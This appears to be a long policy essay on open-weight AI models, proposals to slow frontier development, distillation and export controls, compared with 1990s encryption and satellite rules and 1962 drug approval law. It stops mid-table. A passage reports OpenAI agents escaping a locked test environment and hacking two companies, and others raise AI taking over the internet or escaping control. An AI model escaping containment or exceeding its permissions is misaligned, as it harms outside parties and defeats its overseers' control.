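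Another objection is that limits cannot decide who leads in AI. An article in Just Security on American and Chinese technological power argues that export controls may buy time but are unlikely to succeed once developers worldwide are adapting open models. That is probably true of industrial leadership, but buying time may be enough for security, where the purpose is to repair software before attackers can exploit it.

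Export controls would also force developers to check who their users are. A second Just Security article, on bans on software exports, argues that this would destroy the core of open access and recommends judging open models one by one. Regulators could instead require hosts to check users, and both Truth on the Market and ICLE's *You Can't Export Control the Future* favour more attention to the services through which people use AI. Checks by hosts would leave publication legal and make it harder for an amateur to misuse a large model anonymously, but they would do little against a government with its own chips.

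In *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up*, Jamison (2026) opposes limits on strategic grounds, arguing that the United States should spread its technology while China guards its own. Jamison relied on the July reports that Beijing might restrict its best models. The October draft is much more favorable to open releases than those reports suggested, so American developers cannot count on China leaving the market to them. That could strengthen the case for American open models, because DeepSeek and Zhipu could fill any gap American developers left.

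Truth on the Market rejects the claim that open weights, by discouraging companies from paying for frontier models, are "inherently decelerationist." The funding figures support the rejection so far, since Anthropic's huge share sales in November came while open-weight models were processing most of the text on OpenRouter. Open models might still reduce investment if they caught up completely, because closed developers would then have nothing better to sell. While open models remain several months behind, customers who need the best model have to pay for a closed one.

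## Proposals to slow the frontier on purpose

If AI rules slow development at, all, most do so as a side effect. In 2026, people inside and outside the leading laboratories proposed slowing it deliberately. If only the leading laboratories slowed down, they could lose part of their lead over open-weight models, and many of their customers pay for that lead. How much they would lose depends on whether the developers trailing them make progress on their own or by learning from the leaders.

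### A letter, two essays and a bill

Employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", on July 28, 2026. It asks the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that becomes necessary, according to Nolan (2026) in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The signers, more than 1,200 by the next day, did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that OpenAI endorsed the statement and hoped to work on the tools with the government, other laboratories and "the open-source community".

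A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked at least two other companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the laboratories' position to a game in which both players would gain from cooperating but each does better by betraying the other. Downes (2026), commenting on *We Must Pace the Frontier*, relays Anthropic's similar view that a pause by one laboratory "would change who the front-runner is" and achieve little else.

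In September, Anthropic's chief executive called for a slowdown to begin. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that AI had started to speed up its own development, and that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like OpenAI's, but more capable, might be able to take over the internet. He had seen little point in the pause proposed in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about controlling powerful AI. He now thinks an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk. He proposes that companies admit outside evaluators, that democratic countries agree on limits to the pace of development, and that the United States and its allies seek coordination with authoritarian governments.

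Amodei's sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), outlines a US law that would include risk assessments, outside testing and a "speed limit" on AI that improves AI. Under the speed limit, a company that trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models, and a government agency could lengthen the wait. The company could still use the model for other work, and the waiting period alone would not stop it from selling the model.

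Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company has also delayed the first stage of training its next models from November to January and paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. More than 100 employees are moving to safety and security work.

Amodei said in July that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models", and he has asked for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation (quoted in Willison, 2026). He also warned that people could misuse AI models for cyberattacks or biological attacks.

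The bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar goes much further. It would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) says companies would then have to submit plans before developing a model and get approval before releasing it. The bill would also ban systems with "precursor" traits, such as the ability to deceive humans or help design biological weapons. Individuals who violated it could go to prison for up to 20 years. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, thought the bill faced long odds in the Republican-controlled Congress.

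*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence to include a system that someone could "easily" modify to match human abilities across a broad range of tasks. The summary does not mention open weights. But because anyone can modify an open-weight model, a court could find that the ban covered an open-weight model and not an equally capable closed one.

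### How far open models trail

Recent estimates mostly put open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier. The UK AI Security Institute estimated that range for cyber capabilities in July 2026, and its American counterpart later put GLM-5.3 about four months behind. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* puts the general lag at about six months and describes it as stable over several years. In late July, less than two weeks after Moonshot released Kimi K3, *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* (Artzi, 2026) described what appeared to be a major step towards closing the gap.

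These estimates are too rough to show whether the lag is getting shorter. Two of them cover only hacking, and a model can be close to the frontier in one skill and far behind in another.

Even a constant lag would mean a growing difference in ability, because AI is improving faster than it used to. When METR's time horizon doubled every seven months, a model five months ahead could handle tasks about 1.6 times as long:

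2^(5/7) ≈ 1.6

With the current doubling time of 3.6 months, the same lead makes the tasks about 2.6 times as long:

2^(5/3.6) ≈ 2.6

So the gap could be stable in months while customers with difficult work have more reason than before to pay for a closed model.

The lag also depends on whether the comparison includes unreleased closed models. If a laboratory finishes a model two months before releasing it, an open model that matches it five months after release is seven months behind the laboratory's internal work. Anthropic's pause in releases will make open models appear to catch up with the company even if its internal models are improving as fast as before.

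### What a waiting period does to the gap

Suppose open developers are five months behind the leader, and a wait of 75 days, the middle of Amodei's range, stops the leader's progress completely. If open developers continue at their usual speed, they gain two and a half months and halve the gap. But if half of their progress depends on the leader's new models or published methods, they gain only 1.25 months, which leaves a gap of 3.75 months. If all of their progress depends on the leader, the gap stays at five months.

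In general, the gap in months after n waits is

5 − 2.5 × n × (1 − d)

where d is the share of the followers' progress that depends on the leader. The table shows the gap after repeated waits.

| Waits | Independent followers (d = 0) | Half-dependent followers (d = 0.5) | Fully dependent followers (d = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 3.75 | 5 |
| 2 | 0 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 3 | followers lead by 2.5 | 1.25 | 5 |
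| 4 | followers lead by 5 | 0 | 5 |

The half-dependent followers would probably take longer than this to catch up, because they have less to learn from the leader as they get closer to it.

The calculation exaggerates the effect of Amodei's proposal, because the leader's researchers could keep working with the previous model. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that METR found Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. If so, researchers who gave up AI entirely for 75 days would still make about half their usual progress and lose about 38 days. Independent followers would then narrow the gap only to about 3.75 months after one wait. The possible loss will grow as AI does more of the research.

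Two groups have used a simulation built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to estimate the total effect of many such waits. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, projects that a 60-to-90-day wait after every improvement would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, find that a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. They explain that the delays are short because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly behind the new one.

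If these estimates are right, a 60-day rule would still leave independent followers who start five months behind almost a month behind when the leader reaches superintelligence. The result is very uncertain, because the group's projections are, as Lifland stresses, medians of wide ranges, and nobody can test a simulation of AI that does not exist yet.

Amodei's proposal would also fall well short of the extra year or two that he wants. If the delay grew in proportion to the wait, a one-year delay would require a wait of about 174 days:

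60 × 365/126 ≈ 174

*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) reports that the AI Futures Project has suggested allowing research only with models trained at least nine months earlier. That is longer than the five months by which open models are assumed to trail the frontier. If the leading company followed such a rule alone, its competitors could download free models better than the ones its own researchers were allowed to use.

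Many critics think Anthropic's 14-day wait is too short. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations of models separate self-improving AI from the most dangerous kind. Six 14-day waits would then delay the most dangerous kind by only 84 days, even if research stopped completely during each wait.

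The six-week training delay may matter even less. Lifland's simulation suggests that it puts off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues, though Lifland considers this a slight underestimate. Amodei, however, called the delay "very substantial", because American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart.

### Distillation

The gap calculation depends heavily on how much open developers learn from closed models. The most direct method is distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model many questions or programming tasks, keeps the good answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This is much cheaper than paying experts to write the examples. It requires access to the stronger model but not its weights, so rivals can collect training material from any model sold to the public.

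This creates a problem for Amodei's waiting period. If a company could sell a new model during the wait, a competitor in China could train on the model's answers while the company itself was not allowed to use the model for research. The rule would work better if companies also delayed the model's release, as Anthropic is doing now, but a delay costs them revenue.

In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models. Reuters reported in November, in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, that an unnamed US official said Washington saw distillation as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation in July as a standard technique.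 It is common in the industry and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models.

None of this shows how much Chinese developers depend on distillation. An accusation that a company copied millions of answers does not show how good its model would have been without them. The US official had a reason to emphasise copying, since it would justify sanctions, while people close to Chinese developers had a reason to play it down.

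GLM-5.3 is some evidence against complete dependence on American models. It came close to Mythos Preview in hacking tests, even though Zhipu probably had little chance to train on Mythos's answers, because Anthropic had offered Mythos only to selected organisations. Zhipu may still have learned from other American models.

Anthropic's pause in releases could be a better test of whether Chinese models improve mainly through distillation. If they kept improving at the same rate while the newest American models were unavailable, distillation could not be the main cause. But the pause would have to last for months, and other American developers would have to join it, because Chinese companies could otherwise distil any good model still on sale.

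Even if a crackdown on distillation succeeded, followers would still depend partly on the leaders. They would read published research, hire people from other laboratories, and learn from each new product what is possible. If the leaders slowed down, they would have fewer discoveries to publish, and followers would lose some of this help too.

### Foreign rivals and the supply of chips

The most common objection to slowing American companies is that Chinese ones would catch up. According to Roll Call, Casar acknowledged that some people in the industry oppose a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. The bill's pause has no fixed end. If it lasted a year and stopped American progress completely, independent followers who started five months behind would be seven months ahead by the end of it.

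Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He answers the same objection to his own plan by arguing that the United States has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to hold China back. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises and supports this reply. Amodei backs three bills intended to restrain China: Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security.

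This reply is convincing for a wait of two or three months, since even in the worst case one wait would use up only half of a five-month lead. It is much weaker for the extra year or two he hopes for, because a delay that long would require China to slow down too, either by agreement or for lack of chips.

A shortage of chips could help the United States keep its lead. Chinese developers do not get more computing power when American ones slow down. If the cost of frontier training runs keeps growing 2.4-fold a year, a developer whose spending is five months behind the leader's would have to increase it by about 44% to match it:

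2.4^(5/12) ≈ 1.44

Chips also limit how much a developer gains from using AI to do research. A company that downloads an excellent model for free still needs thousands of chips to run thousands of copies of it on research problems. If much of the progress at the frontier now comes from AI, developers with few chips could fall further behind even if American export controls don't get stricter.

Lifland agrees that China is too close for a long American slowdown, but he thinks reducing the risk to a very low level will take many years. He therefore proposes that the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, use the pause to show China that it is serious, and try to negotiate a slowdown in both countries. If China refused, American companies would resume development as slowly as they could without losing. Sanders and Casar would also commit the United States to seeking international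 agreements and to using export controls to stop superintelligence elsewhere. Either plan could fail, and the United States could lose its whole lead if negotiations failed after five months.

Lifland also prefers to limit computing power directly, by capping how much a company may use for AI research. A cap avoids the need to decide when an improved model counts as new, but it would still apply only to companies the government could inspect.

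### Regulatory capture

Some critics suspect Amodei of regulatory capture, or shaping regulation to a company's advantage. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had used the phrase about the November plan. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that a commercial race is dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when he called for a slower one. Karpf also objects to letting the industry police itself.

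Anthropic would gain from parts of the plan. Outside testing and resident evaluators are fixed costs, which would burden Anthropic less than they would smaller companies. A slowdown that applied equally to all American laboratories would also tend to preserve their ranking, and Amodei promises them time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage" in his September essay. A crackdown on distillation would hurt the cheap open-weight models that compete with Anthropic's.

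The waiting period is harder to explain as regulatory capture. It applies only to models that are significantly better than earlier frontier models, so it would restrict Anthropic and OpenAI but rarely an open-model developer five months behind them. Anthropic has also adopted a wait that its competitors have not. This is only modest evidence of sincerity, because Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait would delay the company's full automation of AI research by just two weeks.

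Some people who would lose from a slowdown also support it. Cappelletti reports that a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind, speaking for himself, endorsed the Sanders and Casar bill, which could halt their employers' most valuable work. Karpf's objection is in any case about who sets the pace, which would be a reason for Congress to choose the length of the wait itself instead of relying on Anthropic's figure.

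### Hidden progress and worried investors

Because laboratories can use unreleased models in their research, a law that delayed only public releases could leave the public knowing less about AI without slowing its development. Amodei's waiting period addresses this by restricting use inside the company, but that makes it much harder to enforce than a ban on sales. A company might describe a major advance as a minor update, or use a new model for "safety research" that also improves its successor.

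annawang proposes a way to check. During training, a developer would regularly send an auditor a hash, a short code calculated from a model's exact weights. Nobody inside the company could use that version, except for safety tests, until a fixed number of days had passed. The developer could continue training it in the meantime. annawang decided against stopping the training as well, because developers would then submit fewer versions for testing. An auditor would still need access to the company's computers to detect a model that it had never registered. Embedded evaluators, who work alongside employees, could provide some of that access.

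Investors have so far reacted calmly to Anthropic's own slowdown. The Straits Times reported that Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day Amodei announced the training delay and the 14-day wait. Some of the rise may have been a recovery, since the shares had dipped below their offer price the week before.

A longer slowdown could worry investors more, because it would shorten the time in which a closed model has no free equivalent. If a closed model earns an extra $1 billion a month until an open one matches it, cutting its lead from five months to two and a half would cost its developer $2.5 billion. Most of that money would go to customers as lower prices, and not necessarily to open developers. Truth on the Market regards such losses as ordinary competition, since customers who prefer the free model show that the better one was not worth its price. That is reasonable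 when the open model has caught up by itself, but less so when a law has held the closed one back.

### Whether open weights are the immediate problem

All the calculations so far assume that the law leaves open developers alone. danielms, who wants a legal halt at the frontier, thinks it can, because open models are too weak to start improving themselves. Astral Codex Ten adds that even if open models eventually became dangerous, closed ones would reach the same level about six months earlier, and people could use that time to prepare with the help of well-behaved closed models. The blog's author expects open-weight development to prove unsustainable in the long run and sees no need to put political effort into banning it now.

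*AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* takes the opposing view, arguing that many open developers include few safeguards and that users can remove those, so the methods Anthropic relies on to make Claude safe offer little protection in open models. This is a strong argument about misuse, since a criminal does not need the best model. It is a much weaker reply to danielms, whose main concern is an AI that escapes human control while improving itself, which would probably happen first at a company with the most capable models and the most chips.

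A slowdown at the frontier would make open models a more urgent concern, because the six months of warning last only while closed developers stay six months ahead. If open developers progressed independently, a complete 75-day stop by closed developers would reduce the warning to three and a half months, and a six-month stop would eliminate it. A government that wanted a longer slowdown would have to include open developers, many of them in China, or accept that the next dangerous model might be one that anyone could download.

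## Export controls on encryption and satellites

People feared that strict rules would send customers to foreign competitors long before the debate about AI. In the 1990s the US government restricted exports of strong encryption software and commercial satellites, and American companies complained that both policies were costing them business. Programmers abroad wrote free encryption software, and a European manufacturer sold satellites that it said contained no controlled American parts. Like the June 2026 order against Anthropic, both policies were export controls, so neither formally restricted sales to Americans.

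### The 40-bit limit

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The key is a number, and its length in bits determines how many keys an eavesdropper may have to try. A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰ possible values, or about 1.1 trillion. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible values, so a 56-bit key has about 65,000 times as many.

Until late 1996, strong encryption was on the US Munitions List alongside weapons, and exporting it required the State Department's permission. Officials wanted to slow its spread because American intelligence agencies relied on reading foreign communications. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) describes an easier route, dating from 1992, for mass-market software. To qualify, a seller had to:

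1. use RC2 or RC4, two encryption methods owned by the American company RSA, with 40-bit keys
2. prevent users from altering the encryption
3. encrypt test data from the State Department with a key that the department supplied, and return the correct result.

The product then moved to the Commerce Department's more lenient list, and the seller did not need a new review for each sale.

Stronger products usually needed a State Department licence. Banks and the foreign branches of American companies could often get one, but other buyers were less likely to. Officials typically decided within a few weeks of a formal application, though sellers could spend much longer negotiating before they applied. One company was still waiting after more than a year for permission to use its own software with its foreign offices, although its government contacts had expected quick approval. The reasons for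 a refusal could be classified, and no independent body heard appeals.

The 40-bit limit gave customers little protection. In 1995 a French researcher used about 120 workstations and a few larger computers to break a message encrypted by Netscape's web browser in eight days. A student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology did the same a few months later with one $83,000 computer, which could try every key in about 15 days:

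2⁴⁰ ÷ 830,000 keys per second ≈ 1.3 million seconds

The limit weakened products inside the United States too. Selling two versions meant paying twice for marketing and support, so many companies sold the weak version everywhere. Netscape offered Americans a stronger browser in shops, but most used the weaker one because they could download it. Some developers also avoided modular designs, fearing that officials would refuse a product if foreigners could replace its encryption with something stronger. Small companies without lawyers were the most likely to leave encryption out.

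The Commerce Department took over most licensing in late 1996. According to the Federalist Society's *Encryption Technology*, the department allowed exports with 56-bit keys if the manufacturer submitted a plan to build products with key recovery, a feature that lets a third party obtain the key. Foreign competitors could then tell customers that American software had a back door.

### Free software from Australia, Canada and Germany

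Programmers outside the United States could ignore the 40-bit limit. The mathematics of strong encryption was public, and Netscape had published SSL, its method for protecting web traffic. In 1995 two programmers in Australia, Eric Young and Tim Hudson, began releasing SSLeay, a free version of SSL with full-strength keys. A mostly European group took over the code in 1998 and renamed it OpenSSL, which later became one of the most widely used encryption programs on the internet.

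Theo de Raadt founded OpenBSD, a free operating system, in 1995 in Canada, where the law let the project export strong encryption in freely available software. In Germany, Werner Koch released the first version of GnuPG in 1997 as a free replacement for PGP, an American program for encrypting email. The export rules were one reason to write a replacement, and patents on the methods that PGP used were another.

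These projects cost very little. Volunteers did much of the work, and Germany's economics ministry later paid for GnuPG's documentation and a Windows version. Copying an existing program cost even less. American export rules did not cover printed books, so PGP's supporters published its source code on paper in 1997, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages to rebuild the program.

Some companies also invested abroad because of the rules. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) reports that PGP, RSA and Sun had acquired expertise abroad and kept it there so they could ship products from countries with looser controls. RSA hired SSLeay's developers in Australia to build a commercial product. The controls moved this investment out of the country, but it went to closed products as well as open ones.

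### Counting foreign products

Hoffman and colleagues, most of them at George Washington University, also counted the foreign competitors. They began with an earlier database, then posted requests on mailing lists, read trade magazines and searched the web for about three weeks.

| | December 1997 | May 1999 |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign encryption products | 656 | 805 |
| Countries producing them | 29 | 35 |
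| Foreign manufacturers and distributors | 474 | 512 |

At least 167 of the 805 products used one of five encryption methods stronger than the 56-bit standard. The researchers judged foreign products to be, on average, as good as American ones.

Americans for Computer Privacy, an industry group that wanted looser controls, helped pay for the survey, and two of the five researchers worked for a company that sold encryption. A bigger limitation is that the survey counted products, not sales. It also did not fully update the 1997 count of 963 American products, so it cannot show that foreigners were gaining market share. Some of the growth may have come from better searching. Mexico's total rose from one to six because the researchers found one company with five products.

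The best example of lost business involved Brokat, a German company founded in 1994. A US advisory committee found that it had won half of the European market for internet banking software by offering stronger encryption than American browsers could. Encryption brought in at most 10% of Brokat's revenue, so American companies had also lost sales of the banking software that used it. But Brokat became insolvent in 2001, after the controls had eased and the dot-com boom had ended.

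Brokat and its Irish competitor Baltimore Technologies sold programs that added strong encryption to Netscape's and Microsoft's browsers rather than replacing them. Check Point, an Israeli maker of network security software, earned 45% of its revenue in the United States. Its American competitors could sell encryption of any strength there, so the export rules cannot explain much of Check Point's success in that market.

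Critics thought foreign supply made the controls pointless. The Cato Institute argued that anyone abroad could download strong encryption for free. The National Research Council disagreed because people did not necessarily use the encryption available to them. Few foreign companies built encryption into popular programs, and the council expected businesses to avoid free software that had no established company behind it. It concluded that the controls had slowed the use of encryption worldwide, though low demand was probably another reason so few people used it.

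OpenSSL's later success shows that the council underestimated free software. But the council was probably right about the early 1990s, when encryption was difficult to use and few people shopped online.

The council could not say how much business American companies had lost. Estimates of the affected market ranged from a few hundred million dollars a year to tens of billions, depending on whether the market included only security products or every program that might include encryption. Even a single lost sale was hard to attribute to export controls, because the customer might have chosen a foreign supplier for its price. The council still saw a risk to America's lead and, as Tech Monitor reported, recommended making products with 56-bit keys easy to export and raising the limit over time.

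### Bernstein's lawsuit and the open-source exemption

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written. The State Department told him the program was a munition and he needed a licence. He sued in February 1995, and a federal judge ruled the following year that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, is speech under the First Amendment.

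In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), the Ninth Circuit upheld a ruling against the encryption export licensing rules by two votes to one. It considered the rules a prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get permission before speaking. Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export conflicted with national security or foreign policy. They had to decide within 90 days or refer the application to the president, who had no deadline, and no court could review the final decision. The rules also treated the same code differently on paper and on a floppy disk.

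The court soon withdrew the decision so it could rehear the case, and the government changed its rules before the rehearing, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. Bernstein also objected to the new rules, but the trial judge ended the case in 2003 because Bernstein no longer had standing to sue.

AI developers therefore cannot rely on the appeals court's opinion as binding precedent. Its reasoning might not cover model weights anyway, because the court stressed that source code is "meant to be read and understood by humans". Weights are billions of numbers that nobody can read in the same way.

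The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) took effect on January 14, 2000. It let anyone publish encryption source code online without a review, provided they sent the government the code's web address or a copy by the time of publication, which they could do by email. The simplest exemption did not cover code whose users had to pay a royalty on products they built with it, but a separate provision let companies export such code on similar terms if it was publicly available.

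The exemption mostly recognised a change that had already happened. SSLeay, OpenBSD, GnuPG and OpenSSL all existed before 2000, and the bureau wrote that it was partly taking account of the "open source" approach to software development. In 2011 the government also stopped applying its export regulations to many publicly available, ready-to-run encryption programs. Visual Compliance's *Publicly Available Mass Market Encryption Software* quotes the government's explanation that anyone could already download them.

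The exemption also gave open-source developers only a small advantage, because the same rules loosened controls on closed products. A company could now sell encryption of any strength to private customers in most countries, usually after a technical review. If the government did not respond, the company could start exporting 30 days after submitting a complete application. Investors are unlikely to have chosen open-source companies over closed ones to avoid that wait.

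The exemption probably had more effect on where people worked. In *Overview of U.S. Encryption Export Regulations (1999)*, a guide for Americans who wanted to contribute to open-source encryption or sponsor it, Hecker (2000) advised readers to consult a lawyer. His draft is dated five days before the new rules took effect. Under those rules, an American volunteer could publish code after sending an email, and an American company could pay for such work at home. There is no well-known estimate of how much money this moved.

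### "ITAR-free" satellites

The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) govern exports of items on the Munitions List. That list had included commercial satellites for most of the time since 1976, but in 1996 the government moved them to the Commerce Department's list. That year a Chinese rocket carrying an American-built satellite failed. Two American manufacturers, Loral and Hughes, were accused of helping China investigate this failure and an earlier one, and their help might have improved Chinese missiles. Congress responded by returning satellites to the Munitions List in March 1999, and both companies later paid heavy fines over the allegations.

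Milbank's *ITAR reform a work in progress* explains that ITAR covered any foreign product that contained a single ITAR-controlled part. Because the United States had an arms embargo on China, a French satellite with one such part could not go there, even for launch on a Chinese rocket.

Alcatel Space, a French manufacturer, began marketing an "ITAR-free" satellite in 2002. A Chinese rocket launched the first one in April 2005. According to The Space Review, after 1999 Chinese operators stopped buying satellites subject to American export rules and chose European ones instead.

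The substitute still depended on American suppliers. SpaceNews reports that Thales Alenia Space complained for years that the State Department was adding ordinary components to the Munitions List to block sales to China. *The Myth of “ITAR-Free”* (Hoffner, 2020) adds that the best-selling model had never been ITAR-free, because some American suppliers had sold parts for it without the required licences. By 2013 the company had abandoned the product line.

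Congress then let the president move satellites back to the Commerce Department's list, and the change took effect in November 2014. But Congress also prohibited exports of these satellites to China (Wolf 2014, *Space Export Controls Update*). American manufacturers therefore got easier access to most foreign customers but not to China, the main market for ITAR-free satellites.

### How much business the satellite rules cost

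A 2007 government study found that American companies' share of world satellite manufacturing fell from 63% in 1996–98 to 41% in 2002–05. The Space Review, which looked only at commercial satellites, reported a fall from 83% to 50%. Neither comparison separates the effect of export controls from the effects of other changes in those years.

The timing is a serious problem because, as Hoffner points out, the revenue figures count a satellite in the year of its launch, often three years or more after the customer ordered it. Customers therefore ordered many of the satellites behind the 63% share before 1996, when ITAR also applied, and many of those launched in 1999 and 2000 before the rules became stricter.

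The satellite market was also in trouble. The satellite phone company Iridium went bankrupt in 1999, and its competitor Globalstar in 2002, after the dot-com crash. Via Satellite (2000) reported that worldwide satellite manufacturing revenue fell from $11.8 billion in 1998 to under $10 billion in 1999. It said that stricter controls were clearly hurting American manufacturers, but that nobody could say exactly how much of the decline they explained. Via Satellite (2008) also blamed outsourcing.

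American manufacturers' share then recovered while the strict rules were still in force, reaching 69% in 2013. This is Hoffner's best evidence that the rules did not permanently drive customers away. The rules may still have done harm, since the share might have been higher without them. ITAR applied both before 1996 and after 1999, but it was stricter in practice in the later period. Under the older rules, China had launched nine American satellites with presidential waivers.

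Estimates of lost sales vary widely. In the 2007 study, the 202 space companies that replied, out of 274 asked, reported losing a total of $2.35 billion in foreign sales between 2003 and 2006 because of licensing problems, or about $0.6 billion a year. Forecast International's *Changing U.S. Export Laws Affect Satellite Production Going Forward* cites a trade group's estimate of $21 billion between 1999 and 2009, or about $2 billion a year, but cautions that European manufacturers had also become competitive on price and technology. Both figures come from an industry that wanted looser rules.

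The Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Space Industry “Deep Dive” Assessment* (2014) asked companies how they had responded to export controls. According to Hoffner's summary, about 26% had avoided exporting products subject to ITAR, and 23% thought the rules had led foreign companies to avoid American parts. Only 2% had moved production or research abroad.

The loss of Chinese customers is the clearest effect of the rules, because the law directly prevented those sales. American companies probably also lost some orders from other countries because buyers disliked the paperwork and delays. But the fall in market share is too large, and fits the timing of the rules too poorly, for ITAR to be the main cause.

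### What differs for frontier AI

Frontier AI resembles satellites in what it costs to build and encryption in how easily people can copy it once the weights are public.

| | Encryption software | Commercial satellites | Frontier AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a substitute | a few programmers' time | factories and years of engineering | hundreds of millions of dollars or more |
| Copying | free and exact | each one must be built | free if the weights are public, otherwise partial, through distillation |
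| Capable foreign producers | hundreds | a few | roughly half a dozen |
| Useful life | many years | often 15 years | months, for customers who need the best |

The last row matters most for investment. An encryption program with 128-bit keys was strong enough in 1999, and nobody can try all those keys today. OpenSSL needed maintenance, but it did not need a bigger budget every year to keep up with a closed competitor. Developers of open AI models do need a growing budget, at least if they want to serve customers who want the best model. Volunteers could replace American encryption, but training a successor to Kimi K3 would require a company or government to pay for the computing power.

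Export controls on closed AI models would also withhold more from foreigners than the encryption rules did. Foreigners could write their own version of SSL from a published description, but distilling a closed model might give them only some of its abilities.

But foreign AI customers would have substitutes sooner than satellite buyers did. Alcatel's first ITAR-free satellite reached orbit six years after the rules changed, while Chinese open-weight models are already available and cheap. How many customers would switch depends on how much they need the best model. The comparison applies mainly to rules that restrict only American companies. A law like SB 53 also covers foreign developers that serve Californians, so it gives their models much less of an advantage.

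Customers who left might also be easier to win back. The National Research Council worried that a business that had installed foreign software would keep it for years because its files and computers would depend on it. AI models are usually easier to replace, so American AI companies could lose many customers during a short restriction but regain them within months, unless those customers had already bought their own hardware to run open models.

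## Approval before sale in medicine, nuclear power and crop genetics

Makers of encryption and satellites needed permission to sell abroad, but a company with a new medicine, reactor or genetically modified crop usually needs permission at home as well. Neither American nor European law yet requires such approval for general-purpose AI models, though the bill from Sanders and Casar would. Economists have studied the older approval systems for half a century, and medicines have the longest record.

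### The 1962 drug amendments

From 1938, American companies had to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug was safe. They could start selling it if the agency did not object within a fixed period. Congress tightened the law in 1962 after thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects in Europe. The FDA had kept thalidomide off the American market under the old law, but some doctors had received it for experimental use.

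The new law required companies to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe. It also gave the FDA control over clinical trials and removed the deadline after which a drug was approved automatically if the agency had not objected.

The number of new drugs introduced each year then fell. Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, counted new chemical entities, which are drugs based on a compound that nobody had sold before. Companies introduced 41.5 a year from 1951 to 1962 and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970.

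To estimate what would have happened without the law, Peltzman assumed that companies want more drugs on the market when they expect to sell more, and that each year they close part of the gap:

new drugs = k × (drugs companies want on the market − drugs already there)

Peltzman fitted this model to data from 1948 to 1962, using prescription sales and spending on doctors to predict demand, and estimated that k was about two-thirds. For the years after 1962, the model predicted about 41 new drugs annually. He therefore attributed the whole decline to the law.

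He also estimated that, because of the decline, patients lost benefits worth $300 million to $400 million a year from drugs that never appeared, and paid about $50 million more because fewer new drugs competed with the old ones. But they saved perhaps $56 million by wasting less on drugs that did not work. The net loss was comparable to a tax of 5% to 10% on all prescriptions. These figures leave out exceptionally harmful or valuable drugs, which Peltzman analysed separately. That is a large omission, since preventing another thalidomide was one of the law's main purposes.

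### Britain as a comparison

Peltzman's model included only demand, so anything else that made drugs harder to develop after 1962 would appear as an effect of the law. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas list several possibilities in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*. Chemists might have made the easy discoveries in the 1950s, better toxicology might have made testing more expensive, and thalidomide might have frightened companies and doctors. One economist thought the number of adventurous new drugs would have fallen even if the FDA had done nothing.

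All these causes should also have affected Britain, which had a strong drug industry. Britain began reviewing the safety of new drugs in 1963 but did not require proof of efficacy until 1971. Grabowski and his co-authors compared how many new drugs each country's industry discovered and introduced per million dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation.

| Period | United States | Britain |
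|---|---|---|
| 1960–61 | 0.232 | 0.408 |
| 1962–66 | 0.054 | 0.232 |
| 1966–70 | 0.039 | 0.144 |
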